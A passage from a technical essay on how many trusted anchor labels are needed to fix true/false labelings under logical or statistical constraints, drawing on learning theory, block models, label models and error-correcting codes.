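100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519.

The last component alone takes 100 anchors on average. Reaching 95 of the 100 components takes about 290 anchors, so almost half of the total goes to the last five.

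With only 100 random anchors, each component has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of receiving none. If training then picks one of the two labelings of each unlabeled component with equal probability, it gets about 18 of the 100 components entirely wrong.

These figures allow the same statement to be drawn more than once, which makes little difference when components are large. When component sizes are unequal, random anchors are more likely to miss the small ones. A component with a share q of all statements receives none of m random anchors with probability (1 − q)ᵐ, so 1,000 anchors have about a 37% chance of missing a component that contains a thousandth of the statements. The original bridge needs 3.5 random anchors on average, compared with two chosen ones, because the four statements about the date come up twice as often as the two about the material.

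The number of random anchors needed depends on how the constraints are arranged, not just on the number of coherent labelings. Imagine 100 bridges, each steel or not, and a statement for every possible group of them that says "an odd number of the bridges in this group are steel". There are again 2¹⁰⁰ coherent labelings, and 100 well-chosen anchors suffice. On average, about 102 random anchors are also enough, compared with 519 in the earlier case, because almost every random statement adds new information until the last few. Nobody would write out so many statements, but the example shows that random anchors are wasteful mainly when the constraints leave many separate components.

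### Being approximately right

Many uses don't require every label to be correct. Suppose a trainer will accept any coherent labeling that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the statements, and will tolerate a probability δ of ending up with a worse one. About

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random anchors are enough, where ln is the natural logarithm.

A labeling that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the statements disagrees with a random anchor with probability greater than ε, so it agrees with all m anchors with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Fewer than N labelings are this bad, so the probability that any of them agrees with all m anchors is below N × e^(−εm). This is at most δ once m reaches the number above. Moran and colleagues use the same step to show that a small set of statements can distinguish all the labelings in a widely separated collection.

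With a million coherent labelings and both ε and δ at 5%, the rule gives 337 anchors, whether there are a thousand statements or a billion. For the 100 equal components, where N is 2¹⁰⁰, it gives 1,447. That is far more than necessary, since 757 random anchors have a 95% chance of reaching every component, which makes every label correct. The excess arises because the rule doesn't depend on how the constraints are arranged, and it adds up the survival probabilities of a vast number of labelings that mostly survive or fail together.

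Learning theorists often replace ln N with a quantity based on the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest group of statements that can take every combination of labels. For parity constraints, the VC dimension is n − r, the same as log₂ N, so the replacement gains little. For the city with at most one cracked bridge, the VC dimension is 1, although the teaching dimension is 1,000. Any two coherent labelings of the city differ on at most two statements, so even a trainer with no anchors gets at least 99.8% of the labels right, but that isn't enough if the purpose is to find the crack.

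The guarantee also covers only statements like the ones the trainer sampled as anchors. If the trainer samples easy statements, a labeling can match the anchors and still be wrong on most of the hard statements.

### The difficulty of finding a smallest defining set

For parity constraints, a computer can find a smallest defining set quickly by solving the equations, even when there are 2¹⁰⁰ coherent labelings. Finding one is much harder for general constraints. Hatami and Maserrat study constraints of the form used in the standard problem 3SAT. Each constraint requires at least one of three conditions to hold, and each condition is either that a particular statement is true or that it is false.

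Even checking whether a given set of anchors is a defining set is coNP-complete. A second coherent labeling that fits the anchors is enough to show that they are not a defining set, but no general method is known for giving a comparably short proof that no second labeling exists. The problem is just as hard with no anchors, when the question is whether a given coherent labeling is the only one.

Deciding whether a given labeling has a defining set of at most k anchors is harder still, under standard assumptions. Hatami and Maserrat show that this problem is complete for Σ₂, the class of questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible response?" Here the choice is a set of anchors, and the responses are the rival labelings that might fit it. Deciding whether any coherent labeling has such a small defining set is equally hard. They prove the same for three-colorings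 of graphs.

Finding a small defining set can be hard even when checking one is easy. Hatami and Maserrat report that a computer can quickly check a defining set for a perfect matching, which pairs off all the points of a network along its links, but that deciding whether a given matching has a defining set of a certain size is NP-complete.

Goldman and Kearns show that if someone can list all the coherent labelings, the teacher's problem becomes the set cover problem. A statement covers the rival labelings that get it wrong, and the teacher wants the fewest statements that together cover every rival. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, but repeatedly choosing the statement that rules out the most remaining rivals gives a set within a logarithmic factor of it. Crowston and colleagues report that a trainer who must choose the whole list without knowing the truth can also get within a logarithmic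 factor, and that no efficient method can do substantially better unless P = NP.

All these results concern the worst case. If the usual assumptions hold, they rule out a fast general method, but particular sets of constraints may still be easy.

### Label counts for reasoning shortcuts

The same counting problem arises in neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network that recognizes concepts, such as the digits in images, with explicit rules about those concepts. Developers often label only the final result. If two handwritten digits are labeled only with their sum, 10, nine pairs fit, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). In these systems, a rival labeling is called a *reasoning shortcut*, meaning that the network satisfies the rules with the wrong concepts.

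*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that if M combinations of concepts lead to the same result, and the network can map them in any way, the number of shortcuts is multiplied by Mᴹ. For the nine pairs that sum to 10, this factor is about 387 million. Its base-2 logarithm is less than 29, so the lower bound on the number of anchors grows far more slowly than the number of shortcuts.

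*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves bounds on how many labels are needed to identify the intended mapping from a network's outputs to concepts. Each label states which of r concepts an output stands for. If k wrong mappings also satisfy the rules, a learner needs at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up, in the worst case. Labeling every output on which the valid mappings disagree is always enough. A learner that knows all the valid mappings and always asks about the output with the most candidate concepts needs at most k labels. When r = 2, the lower bound and the k-label upper bound are the same as the earlier log₂ N and N − 1 bounds, with N = k + 1.

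Their main example has four outputs that stand for the digits 0 to 3 in some order. The rules say that the first and last digits sum to 3, and so do the middle two. Eight mappings fit. Labeling any one output determines its partner and leaves two mappings, so a second label on one of the other two outputs completes the identification. (The introduction to the paper says that the first label leaves four mappings, but its worked example correctly gives two.)

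Takemura and colleagues present their estimates for random and greedy selection as observations, without proof. For random selection, they suggest an average of about (outputs ÷ disputed outputs) × k log₂ k labels. When k = 1, this gives zero, but two mappings remain, so at least one label is needed. In the four-output example, k is 7 and the formula gives about 20, but the true average is 3. The first pair takes one label, and reaching the other takes two more on average.

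If k rival mappings remain, at most k labels are needed to eliminate them, provided each label is on an output that the remaining mappings dispute, because each such label eliminates at least one rival. Greedy selection, which tries to eliminate as many mappings as possible with each label, has been estimated to typically need about k log₂ k labels or fewer, but that is a looser limit than k when k is greater than 2. Both estimates are based on the number of rivals, but how many of them each label removes matters more.

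Takemura and colleagues also ran a repair procedure on eight benchmark tasks. It repeatedly finds a wrong mapping that satisfies the rules and fixes one output on which that mapping is wrong. They compared this greedy procedure with a random one, allowing up to 100 steps.

| Task | Outputs | Wrong mappings found | Labels added, greedy | Labels added, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
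| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | failed | 7.1 (80% of runs) |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | 21 | failed |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | failed | failed |

On the four tasks with handwritten digits, one or two labels were enough. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the greedy procedure labeled every output, so the rules saved no labels. This may overstate how many labels are needed, since the procedure does not search for a smallest set and the rules for these tasks came from only a few made-up examples. The failures are puzzling because 100 steps should have been enough. Each greedy step should fix a new output, and labeling all 8 or 21 outputs always identifies the mapping. The cause is probably in the implementation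 or in how the experiment encoded the tasks.

A few labels can also make a large difference in experiments that train networks. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), Andolfi and Giunchiglia added one labeled example per concept to DeepProbLog, an established neurosymbolic system. The system's F1 score for recognizing the concepts rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the network sees pairs of digits labeled with their sum, and from 25% to 94% on a task with geometric shapes.

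*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) also used one labeled image per concept. Its method reached 96% accuracy on the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searches the rule-satisfying solutions without anchors. On small Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, the accuracies were 99% and 32%. The methods also differ in other respects, such as how many candidate solutions they keep for each example, so the anchors may not account for the whole gain.

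A few labels are enough because the network has learned to place images that look alike close together, so a labeled 7 helps with thousands of other 7s. If the digit in each image were a separate unknown, we would still need roughly one label for every pair of images, even knowing all the sums.

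## When unlabeled data finds the groups and anchors only name them

The constraints so far have been exact rules, but true and false statements can also differ statistically, for instance in a model's activations or in how several judges mark them. With enough unlabeled statements, a trainer may be able to sort them into two groups without knowing which group contains the true ones, and then needs labels only to name the groups. Because the groups usually overlap, a single label can mislead, and the number of labels needed depends on the amount of overlap.

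### Naming two overlapping groups

Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover solved an idealized version of this problem in 1995. Mey and Loog (2020) explain the argument in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*. Each statement is true with some fixed probability. A measurement of the statement, such as a probe's output, follows one distribution for true statements and another for false ones, so the measurements of unlabeled statements follow a mixture of the two.

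Castelli and Cover assume that the trainer has unlimited unlabeled data and so knows the mixture exactly. They also assume that the mixture is *identifiable*, meaning that only one pair of distributions from the family under consideration, combined in only one proportion, could have produced it. The trainer can then work out the distributions f_A and f_B of the two groups and the share w of statements in group A, but still doesn't know which group is the true one. The trainer calculates how probable the labeled examples would be if A were the true group and if B were, and picks the group that makes them more probable.

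With n labels, the probability of picking the wrong one falls roughly as Bⁿ, where

B = 2√(w(1 − w)) × ∫ √(f_A(x) f_B(x)) dx.

The integral measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never produce the same measurement, in which case one label is enough. The factor in front is 1 for groups of equal size and smaller for unequal groups, because the proportion of "true" labels then also helps show which group is which.

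For example, suppose half the statements are true, and the scores in the two groups follow normal distributions with means +1 and −1 and standard deviation 1. Then B is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. The trainer adds the scores of the anchors labeled true, subtracts those of the anchors labeled false, and concludes that the +1 group is the true one if the total is positive. If that group is the true one, the total has mean n and standard deviation √n, so it is negative only when it falls more than √n standard deviations below its mean.

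| Labels | Chance of naming the groups wrongly | Average error on new statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| 9 | 0.13% | 16.0% |

The overlap causes an error of 15.9% even when the trainer names the groups correctly, so labels after the ninth can barely reduce the error. Mey and Loog note that without strong assumptions about the data, the gap to the best classifier usually shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

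### When unlabeled data does not determine the groups

Unlabeled data can easily fail to identify the groups. Suppose the only measurement is one judge's verdict, and the judge marks 60% of statements true. Perhaps 60% are true and the judge is always right, or half are true and the judge accepts 80% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones. The judge may also be guessing. More unlabeled statements would only confirm the 60% figure, so the trainer would need labels to estimate the judge's error rates as well as to name the groups.

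The example with scores worked because a mixture of two normal distributions can be separated into two normal distributions in only one way. If the real scores have another shape, the best-fitting pair of normal distributions may divide the statements in the wrong place, and more unlabeled data will not correct the error. Mey and Loog warn that unlabeled data can make a classifier worse when a method's assumptions are false, and that one usually cannot check them.

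Unlabeled data shows only how common each measurement is, so it is also useless when the rule that assigns labels has nothing to do with that.

Even groups that a trainer has found correctly may contain both true and false statements. In a 2007 result that Mey and Loog also describe, Philippe Rigollet analyzed a trainer who names each group by a majority vote of its labels. The error again falls exponentially, but more slowly when the groups are more mixed. If 90% of a group's statements are true, the majority of five random labels is wrong 0.9% of the time. If only 55% are true, the majority is wrong 41% of the time.

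Cholaquidis, Fraiman and Sued (2018), in *On semi-supervised learning*, do not assume a particular shape for the distributions. Their algorithm starts from a few labeled points and repeatedly labels whichever nearby point it can classify most confidently. As the amount of unlabeled data grows, one label per group is enough to reach the best possible accuracy if each group forms one connected region, the data are sparser near the boundary between groups, and the labeled points lie well inside their groups. Cholaquidis and colleagues conclude that the approach works only for very well-conditioned problems. In their test on speech sounds, the results depended strongly on which examples had labels.

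### How much further labels help

With unlimited unlabeled data, a learner can find the groups without labels. In *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, Lelarge and Miolane (2019) calculate the best possible accuracy when data are limited. They study two equally common groups in a high-dimensional space. The groups' centers lie at distance 1 from the origin in opposite directions, and each point deviates from its center by normal noise with the same variance in every dimension. The number of points is proportional to the number of dimensions.

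With no labels, the error on a new point is 50%, because swapping the names of the two groups leaves the data equally probable. Labeling a vanishingly small fraction of the points is enough to remove this symmetry. The error then equals that of the best method without labels when its groups are named correctly. The table gives error rates calculated from the formulas for as many data points as dimensions.

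| Noise variance | Vanishing fraction labeled | 20% labeled, other points ignored | 20% labeled, all points used | All labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.9% | 9.1% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 33% | 28% | 22% |
| 4 | 50% | 46% | 46% | 41% |

At low noise, the unlabeled points reveal the groups almost completely, and labeling everything lowers the error by only 0.2 percentage points. At a variance of 1 or more, they reveal nothing by themselves, so the learner must rely almost entirely on labels. Combining labeled and unlabeled data clearly beats using either alone only in a narrow range between these cases.

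Lelarge and Miolane see similar diminishing returns in image classification. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the MixMatch method had an error rate of 11.08% with 250 labels and 6.24% with 4,000. Ordinary training with all 50,000 labels gave 4.17%.

### Noisy links between statements

A trainer may have evidence about pairs of statements instead of a measurement of each one. Two statements from the same source may, for example, be more likely than other pairs to be both true or both false. The *stochastic block model* is a standard model of this kind of evidence. Each of n nodes gets one of two hidden labels by a fair coin toss. Any two nodes are then linked with probability a/n if their labels match and b/n if they differ. Each node has about (a + b)/2 links on average, regardless of n.

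These links resemble the constraints between pairs in the bridge example, except that a link only makes matching labels more likely. The same symmetry holds, because flipping every hidden label leaves the probability of every link unchanged. As Yu and Polyanskiy (2022) point out in *Ising Model on Locally Tree-like Graphs*, this means no algorithm can get more than half the labels right on average from the links alone. Researchers therefore usually score an algorithm on how well it separates the groups, regardless of which label it gives each one.

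By that standard, an algorithm can beat chance in a large network exactly when

(a − b)² > 2(a + b).

*A Proof Of The Block Model Threshold Conjecture* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2013) gives an efficient algorithm for detecting the groups above the threshold. Mossel, Neeman and Sly had already proved that no algorithm can succeed below it, and Laurent Massoulié independently found another proof of the result above it. In a network with three links per node on average, if a = 5 and b = 1, five-sixths of the links join nodes in the same group, and the groups are detectable because (a − b)² = 16 is greater than 2(a + b) = 12. If a = 4 and b = 2, two-thirds of the links still join nodes in the same group, but (a − b)² is only 4, so no algorithm can do better than chance.

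### What a small fraction of labels changes

In *Global and Local Information in Clustering Labeled Block Models*, Kanade, Mossel and Schramm (2014) add anchors to this model by revealing each node's true label with a small probability. They prove that if an algorithm has found groups that match the hidden ones better than chance, the number of labels needed to name them does not grow with the network. Their general bound is very loose. For two groups that match the hidden ones on 60% of nodes, it requires several million labels. But a random anchor agrees with the correct naming 60% of the time, so a majority vote of about 65 anchors picks that naming with 95% probability, even in a network of a billion nodes.

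Anchors also make *local algorithms* useful. A local algorithm labels each node using only the nearby part of the network. Without anchors, it cannot beat chance even when the groups are easy to detect. It might detect that two neighbors probably belong to the same group, but it cannot ensure that distant parts of the network call the same group "true". If a small random fraction of nodes have labels, every region contains some of them, so the algorithm can name the groups consistently across the network.

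Kanade and colleagues show that above the threshold, a local algorithm can beat chance with any positive fraction of labels by taking a vote among the labeled nodes at a certain distance. Far enough above the threshold, a vanishing fraction of labels lets a local algorithm match the best algorithm that sees the whole unlabeled network. They conjectured that with two groups and any fraction of labels, local algorithms are as good as any others. Yu and Polyanskiy proved this for all values of a and b. Their proof also covers the setting of *Local Algorithms for Block Models with Side Information* (2015), in which every node has a label that may be wrong.

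A vanishing fraction of labels does not move the threshold. If (a − b)² < 2(a + b) and a fraction p of nodes have labels, Kanade and colleagues prove that in a large network the average accuracy exceeds 50% by at most

½ √(p / (1 − (a − b)² / (2(a + b)))).

For a = 4 and b = 2, labeling 1% of nodes can raise accuracy to at most 56%, and labeling 0.01% to at most 50.6%. The labels give some information about nearby nodes, but the links are too noisy to carry it far.

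*Phase transitions in semisupervised clustering of sparse networks* (Zhang, Moore and Zdeborová, 2014) reports that for two groups, the threshold disappears once any fixed fraction of nodes have labels. This is compatible with the proof. With a fixed fraction, some nodes are always near an anchor, so accuracy is above chance everywhere and rises smoothly as the links become more informative. As the fraction shrinks toward zero, the advantage below the threshold shrinks too.

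Results can differ when the groups are unequal in size. *Recovering asymmetric communities in the stochastic block model* (Caltagirone, Lelarge and Miolane, 2016) studies networks with many links per node, where a node's number of links gives no information about its group. If the smaller group contains less than about 21% of the nodes, there is a range below the threshold where local algorithms become much more accurate once the fraction of labeled nodes passes a certain minimum. A set with few true statements could fall in this range, in which case a handful of anchors would help little.

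Labels can also help below the threshold when there are many groups. If two anchors on different branches of the network around a node share a label, the node probably has that label too, because anchors are unlikely to agree by chance when there are many possible labels, though they often do when the only labels are "true" and "false".

Even a network with detectable groups leaves some nodes undetermined. With three links per node on average, about 5% of nodes have no links. Each of these needs its own label, like a component with a single statement.

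### Three judges and no answer key

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate clinicians' error rates when several of them assess the same patients and nobody knows the right answers. Machine-learning researchers now use similar methods, called *label models*, to combine imperfect labels from many sources. One source's labels are not enough to reveal its accuracy, but agreement among three sources provides information about how accurate each one is.

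The model assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so that on statements with the same truth value, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. In the simplest version, judge i is right with probability aᵢ on true and false statements alike. Let cᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

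a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = (1 + c₁c₂)/2.

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of statements, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, the other two values are 0.6 and 0.4, and the judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If it is −0.8, the other two are −0.6 and −0.4, and the judges are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time.

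The two solutions differ in that "true" and "false" are swapped throughout, as with a probe and its reversal. Both predict the same verdicts with the same frequencies, so no number of unlabeled statements is enough to choose between them.

The same also holds when judges have different error rates on true and false statements. The seven unknowns are then two error rates for each of the three judges and the share of statements that are true. The three verdicts can form eight patterns, and because the patterns' frequencies sum to 1, they provide seven independent numbers. Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel, who studies how to evaluate classifiers without an answer key, solved the resulting equations exactly and found two solutions. The method fails if a judge's verdicts are unrelated to the truth, because the calculation above would then divide by zero.

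Corrada-Emmanuel also uses impossible results, such as a negative value for a square, as a warning that the judges' errors are not independent. But dependent errors can also produce plausible results. Suppose judge 3 copies judge 2, who is right 80% of the time, while judge 1 is still right 90% of the time. Judges 2 and 3 now always agree, so the same calculation puts their accuracy at 100% and judge 1's at 74%.

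### The better-than-chance assumption

Users of label models usually choose between the two solutions by assuming that the judges are right more often than not. Like an anchor, this assumption supplies the missing bit of information from outside the data. Even a quite weak assumption can be enough. It could be either that one particular judge beats chance or that most of the statements are true.

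The assumption that judges beat chance can fail on some statements even if the judges are reliable elsewhere. Examples include questions about common misconceptions and statements written to deceive the judges. If three judges with independent errors are right on 30%, 35% and 40% of such questions, they agree with each other as often as judges who are right on 70%, 65% and 60%. A trainer who assumes that the judges beat chance will accept the second set of figures, which ranks them in reverse order and is therefore a bad guide to choosing a supervisor.

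A few trusted labels would reveal the mistake, but they have to be on the same kind of question, because the judges do beat chance on easier ones.

### One label per component or a few per dataset

With exact constraints, 100 separate components needed at least 100 anchors, and about 519 if the trainer chose statements at random. Label models can need far fewer anchors. When the three judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right on 90.2% of statements. A trainer who checks whether the majority verdict matches at least two of three random anchors will choose the correct solution 97% of the time, whether there are a thousand statements or a million.

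This approach needs fewer anchors because it assumes that each judge is equally accurate on every statement, so an anchor on one statement is also evidence about the others. The bridge's constraints did not connect its date and its material in this way. However, the labels are only as accurate as the judges allow, and some will be wrong however many anchors confirm the orientation.

All this works only if the two groups are the true and false statements, rather than groups that follow some other feature. Zhang and colleagues found a counterexample in a network of 1,222 political blogs from the 2004 US election. The block model that best fits the links separates heavily linked blogs from the rest, rather than liberal blogs from conservative ones. Their algorithm often settled on that division when it had few labels but found the political one when it had enough, so the labels had to select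 the grouping as well as name it.

Checking whether the groups track truth takes more anchors than naming them. If the groups are unrelated to truth, 20 random anchors have only about a 1% chance of matching either naming on 16 or more statements. If the groups are 90% accurate, the anchors have about a 96% chance of matching the correct naming that well. Twenty anchors are therefore usually enough to detect a feature unrelated to truth, but a feature such as common belief, which might agree with the truth on 95% of statements, would easily pass the same test.

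## Independent errors in the anchors and how constraints spread or expose them

All the counts of anchors so far assume that every anchor is correct. In practice, people who look up labels sometimes make mistakes. An error is *independent* if it tells us nothing about whether the other anchors are wrong, as when different people occasionally misread different records. (Errors with a common cause, such as a misprint in a guidebook that everyone uses, behave very differently.)

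### One wrong anchor

Suppose a component has 100 statements with exact constraints, and the trainer has a single anchor, which is right with probability 70%. All 100 labels are right if the anchor is right and wrong if it is wrong. Spreading the anchor's label this way doesn't change the average accuracy, so on average 30 labels are wrong, the same number as if someone with 70% accuracy had labeled each statement separately.

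The constraints do change how the errors are distributed. With separate labels, about 30 of the 100 are wrong, give or take 5, and the chance that all are right is practically zero. With one anchor, that chance is 70%. This is an advantage if a single mistake would make the whole set unusable, but it makes accuracy harder to measure. If a test has 1,000 statements in ten such components, the measured accuracy typically differs from 70% by about 14 percentage points, because the test is in effect a sample of ten. With 1,000 separate labels, the typical difference would be 1.4 points.

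### Several anchors in one component

When a trainer places several anchors in the same component, the constraints make each anchor a vote on the same question, even if the anchors label different statements. In the bridge example, marking s1 true and marking s2 false are both votes for a date before 1900. If one anchor marks s1 true and another marks s2 true, at least one of them is wrong.

With three anchors that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when at most one anchor is wrong. This has probability

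0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Five anchors raise it to 83.7%. For larger numbers, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a simple limit. If n independent anchors are each right with probability r, where r is above 1/2, the majority is wrong with probability at most

exp(−2n(r − 1/2)²).

For r = 0.7 the exponent is −0.08n, so 58 anchors are enough for 99% accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound, and an exact calculation shows that 31 are enough.

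| Accuracy of each anchor | Majority of three | Majority of five | Anchors for 99%, Hoeffding | Anchors for 99%, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 922 | 539 |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 231 | 133 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 58 | 31 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 15 | 5 |

Halving the anchors' margin over chance roughly quadruples the number of anchors needed. In *Asymptotic Bayes risk of semi-supervised learning with uncertain labeling*, Léger and Couillet (2024) found the same pattern for points drawn from two overlapping normal distributions in many dimensions, where some points have labels of known reliability. A label that is right with probability r is worth about (2r − 1)² of a label known to be correct. At 70% this is 0.16, so it takes about six such labels to replace one known to be correct. If every point has a 70% label, the learner does about as well as it would with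 labels known to be correct on 16% of the points.

Adding a second anchor to a component doesn't make the vote more accurate, because the two anchors either agree or tie. But a disagreement shows where a third anchor would help. If each anchor is right 70% of the time, two anchors disagree 42% of the time, and when they agree they are right 84% of the time. If a trainer gets a third label only where the first two disagree, accuracy is 78.4%, the same as with three labels for every component, but the average is only 2.42 labels per component.

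### A hundred components

Suppose there are 100 equal components, each with three 70% anchors. On average, they divide as follows:

| Wrong anchors in the component | Components | Do the anchors conflict? | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | no | right |
| 1 | 44 | yes | right |
| 2 | 19 | yes | wrong |
| 3 | 3 | no | wrong |

The trainer sees a conflict in 63 components, and the vote settles 44 of them correctly. In about three others, all the anchors agree on the wrong labeling, and no constraint reveals the mistake.

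If the 300 anchors fall on random statements instead, average accuracy drops from 78% to about 75%, because some components get only one anchor or none.

Getting every component right takes far more anchors. For a 99% chance of this, the probability of error in each component has to be about 0.01%. By Hoeffding's inequality, 116 anchors per component are enough, and the exact number needed is 79, or 7,900 in all. If every anchor were correct, 100 in all would be enough. The number per component grows only with the logarithm of the number of components. With 10,000 components instead of 100, the Hoeffding bound rises by 58 anchors per component.

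### Anchors as an error-correcting code

Error-correcting codes address a similar problem in sending data over noisy channels. A code permits only certain strings of bits, chosen so that a few errors cannot turn one permitted string into another. Here the permitted strings are the sequences of labels that coherent labelings give to the anchored statements.

Suppose any two coherent labelings differ on at least d anchored statements. If between 1 and d − 1 anchors are wrong, the full set of anchor labels doesn't match any coherent labeling, so the trainer can tell there is an error. If fewer than d/2 anchors are wrong, the true labeling matches more anchors than any other coherent labeling does, so choosing the coherent labeling that matches the most anchors corrects every error.

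With anchors on s1 to s4, the permitted strings for the bridge are 1010 and 0101, so d is 4 and the trainer can detect up to three errors and correct one. Two errors could turn 1010 into 1100, which the trainer can tell is wrong but cannot correct, because it is equally far from both permitted strings. If the trainer adds anchors on s5 and s6, d falls to 2, because two coherent labelings can now differ on the material alone. The trainer can detect one error about the material but cannot tell whether the anchor on s5 or the one on s6 is wrong.

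The guarantee covers the worst case, so it can greatly understate how many random errors can be corrected. For 100 components with three anchors each, d is 3, so voting is guaranteed to correct only one error. In the example above, it corrected 44 because the errors fell in different components.

Constraints on larger groups of statements can correct errors with fewer anchors than repetition needs. Suppose there are four bridges, A to D, and one statement for each that says it is steel. Three more statements each say that an odd number of bridges in a group are steel, and the groups are A, B and C; A, B and D; and A, C and D. The seven statements form a code that Richard Hamming devised around 1950. There are 16 coherent labelings, and any two differ on at least three statements, so seven anchors, one for each statement, can correct any single error. If each anchor is 95% accurate, all the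 labels will be correct 96% of the time. With four anchors, one for each bridge, they would all be correct 81% of the time, and with twelve anchors, three for each bridge, 97% of the time.

When each of the seven anchors is 70% accurate, they succeed only 33% of the time, because usually more than one is wrong. All these figures are for a procedure that finds the closest coherent labeling. A language model given deliberately wrong starting labels might not find it.

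### Implications

When constraints require two labels to match or to differ, an error spreads in the same way whether the wrong label is "true" or "false". An implication such as "if s1, then s5" carries only "true" from s1 to s5 and only "false" from s5 to s1.

Suppose ten statements about a bridge that opened in 1855 run in ten-year steps from "it opened before 1810" to "it opened before 1900". Each implies the next. The first five are false and the last five are true. If an anchor wrongly marks "before 1820" true, all the later statements must be true too, so the four statements from 1820 to 1850 get the wrong label. If an anchor wrongly marks "before 1860" false, all the earlier statements must be false too, which they are, so only one label is wrong. The number of wrong labels grows with the distance between the wrong anchor and the point where the true labels change.

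The direction also determines which other anchors can expose the mistake. An anchor that correctly marks "before 1850" false contradicts the wrong label on "before 1820", but anchors that mark statements with later dates true do not, however many there are. If all the constraints are implications from one statement to another, labeling every statement true violates none of them, and neither does labeling every statement false. Anchors that all have the same label therefore never contradict one another, even if most are wrong. A trainer who takes anchors only from a list of established facts would get no warning of errors in the list, so including some statements known to be false is worthwhile.

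### Constraints that sometimes fail

Many links between statements, such as coming from the same source, have exceptions. *Decoding binary node labels from censored edge measurements* (2014) examines how much better connected a network must be for its labels to be recoverable when some links are wrong than when all are exact.

In a chain of statements, let each link independently give the wrong relation between its two ends with probability e. An anchor k links away gives the right label if an even number of those links are wrong, since two wrong links cancel out. To find the probability of this, we can score each link +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The average score is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e, and the product of k scores is +1 exactly when the label is right. Because the links are independent, the product averages (1 − 2e)ᵏ, so the label is right with probability

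(1 + (1 − 2e)ᵏ) / 2.

For e = 0.1, a perfect anchor gives these accuracies:

| Links from the anchor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 51% |

If the anchor is right with probability r, the margin of a label inferred from it shrinks by a further factor of 2r − 1. When r is 70%, this factor is 0.4, about the same as the effect of four more links, and the label five links away is right only 57% of the time.

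With exact links, one correct anchor settles a chain of any length. With e = 0.1, a trainer who wants at least 75% accuracy everywhere must place anchors so that every statement is within three links of one. A chain of 1,000 statements then needs 143 anchors.

Weak labels on every statement can replace a few good anchors. *Inference in Sparse Graphs with Pairwise Measurements and Side Information* (Foster, Reichman and Sridharan, 2017) studies networks in which each link is wrong with a small probability e, and each node has a weak label that is wrong with a larger probability, still below 1/2. In a chain without labels, every method gets a fixed fraction of the nodes wrong, even if we may flip all its answers before counting errors. With the weak labels, the number of errors is at most about e times the number of nodes, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the labels' accuracy.

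Their method for chains and trees considers only labelings that break about as many links as we expect to be wrong, and picks the one that agrees with the most weak labels. It works because the wrong links divide the chain into long stretches. Within a stretch, the links show which labels should match, so a majority vote over hundreds of weak labels can decide the whole stretch at once. The remaining mistakes tend to be near the wrong links, because the votes don't show exactly where a stretch ends.

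The guarantee is loose. For 100,000 statements with labels that are 70% accurate, if one link in 1,000 is wrong, the formula allows about 60,000 errors at 95% confidence, more than the 30,000 that would result from accepting the labels as they are. If one link in 10,000 is wrong, it allows about 10,000.

In networks with loops, some links can also reveal errors in others. A labeling that is wrong on part of a group of statements breaks no more links than the true one only if at least half of the links around that part are wrong. Foster and colleagues therefore find that if dividing a small group always cuts at least Δ links, the share of errors is roughly e raised to the power Δ/2, with the exponent rounded up. For e = 1% and Δ = 3, this is about one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, ignoring constants. As with codes, the minimum separation between the true labeling and the alternatives determines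 how many errors can be tolerated.

### When distant anchors still help

Any single anchor loses its influence with distance, but many distant anchors together may keep theirs. Suppose the statements form a tree in which each statement is linked to m others below it. The trainer has anchors on all mᵏ statements k links from the top and wants to know the top statement's label.

If we count each anchor as a vote of +1 or −1, its average contribution toward the right answer is (1 − 2e)ᵏ. The total signal is then mᵏ(1 − 2e)ᵏ, while random variation in mᵏ votes is on the order of √(mᵏ). The ratio of signal to variation is

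(m(1 − 2e)²)^(k/2).

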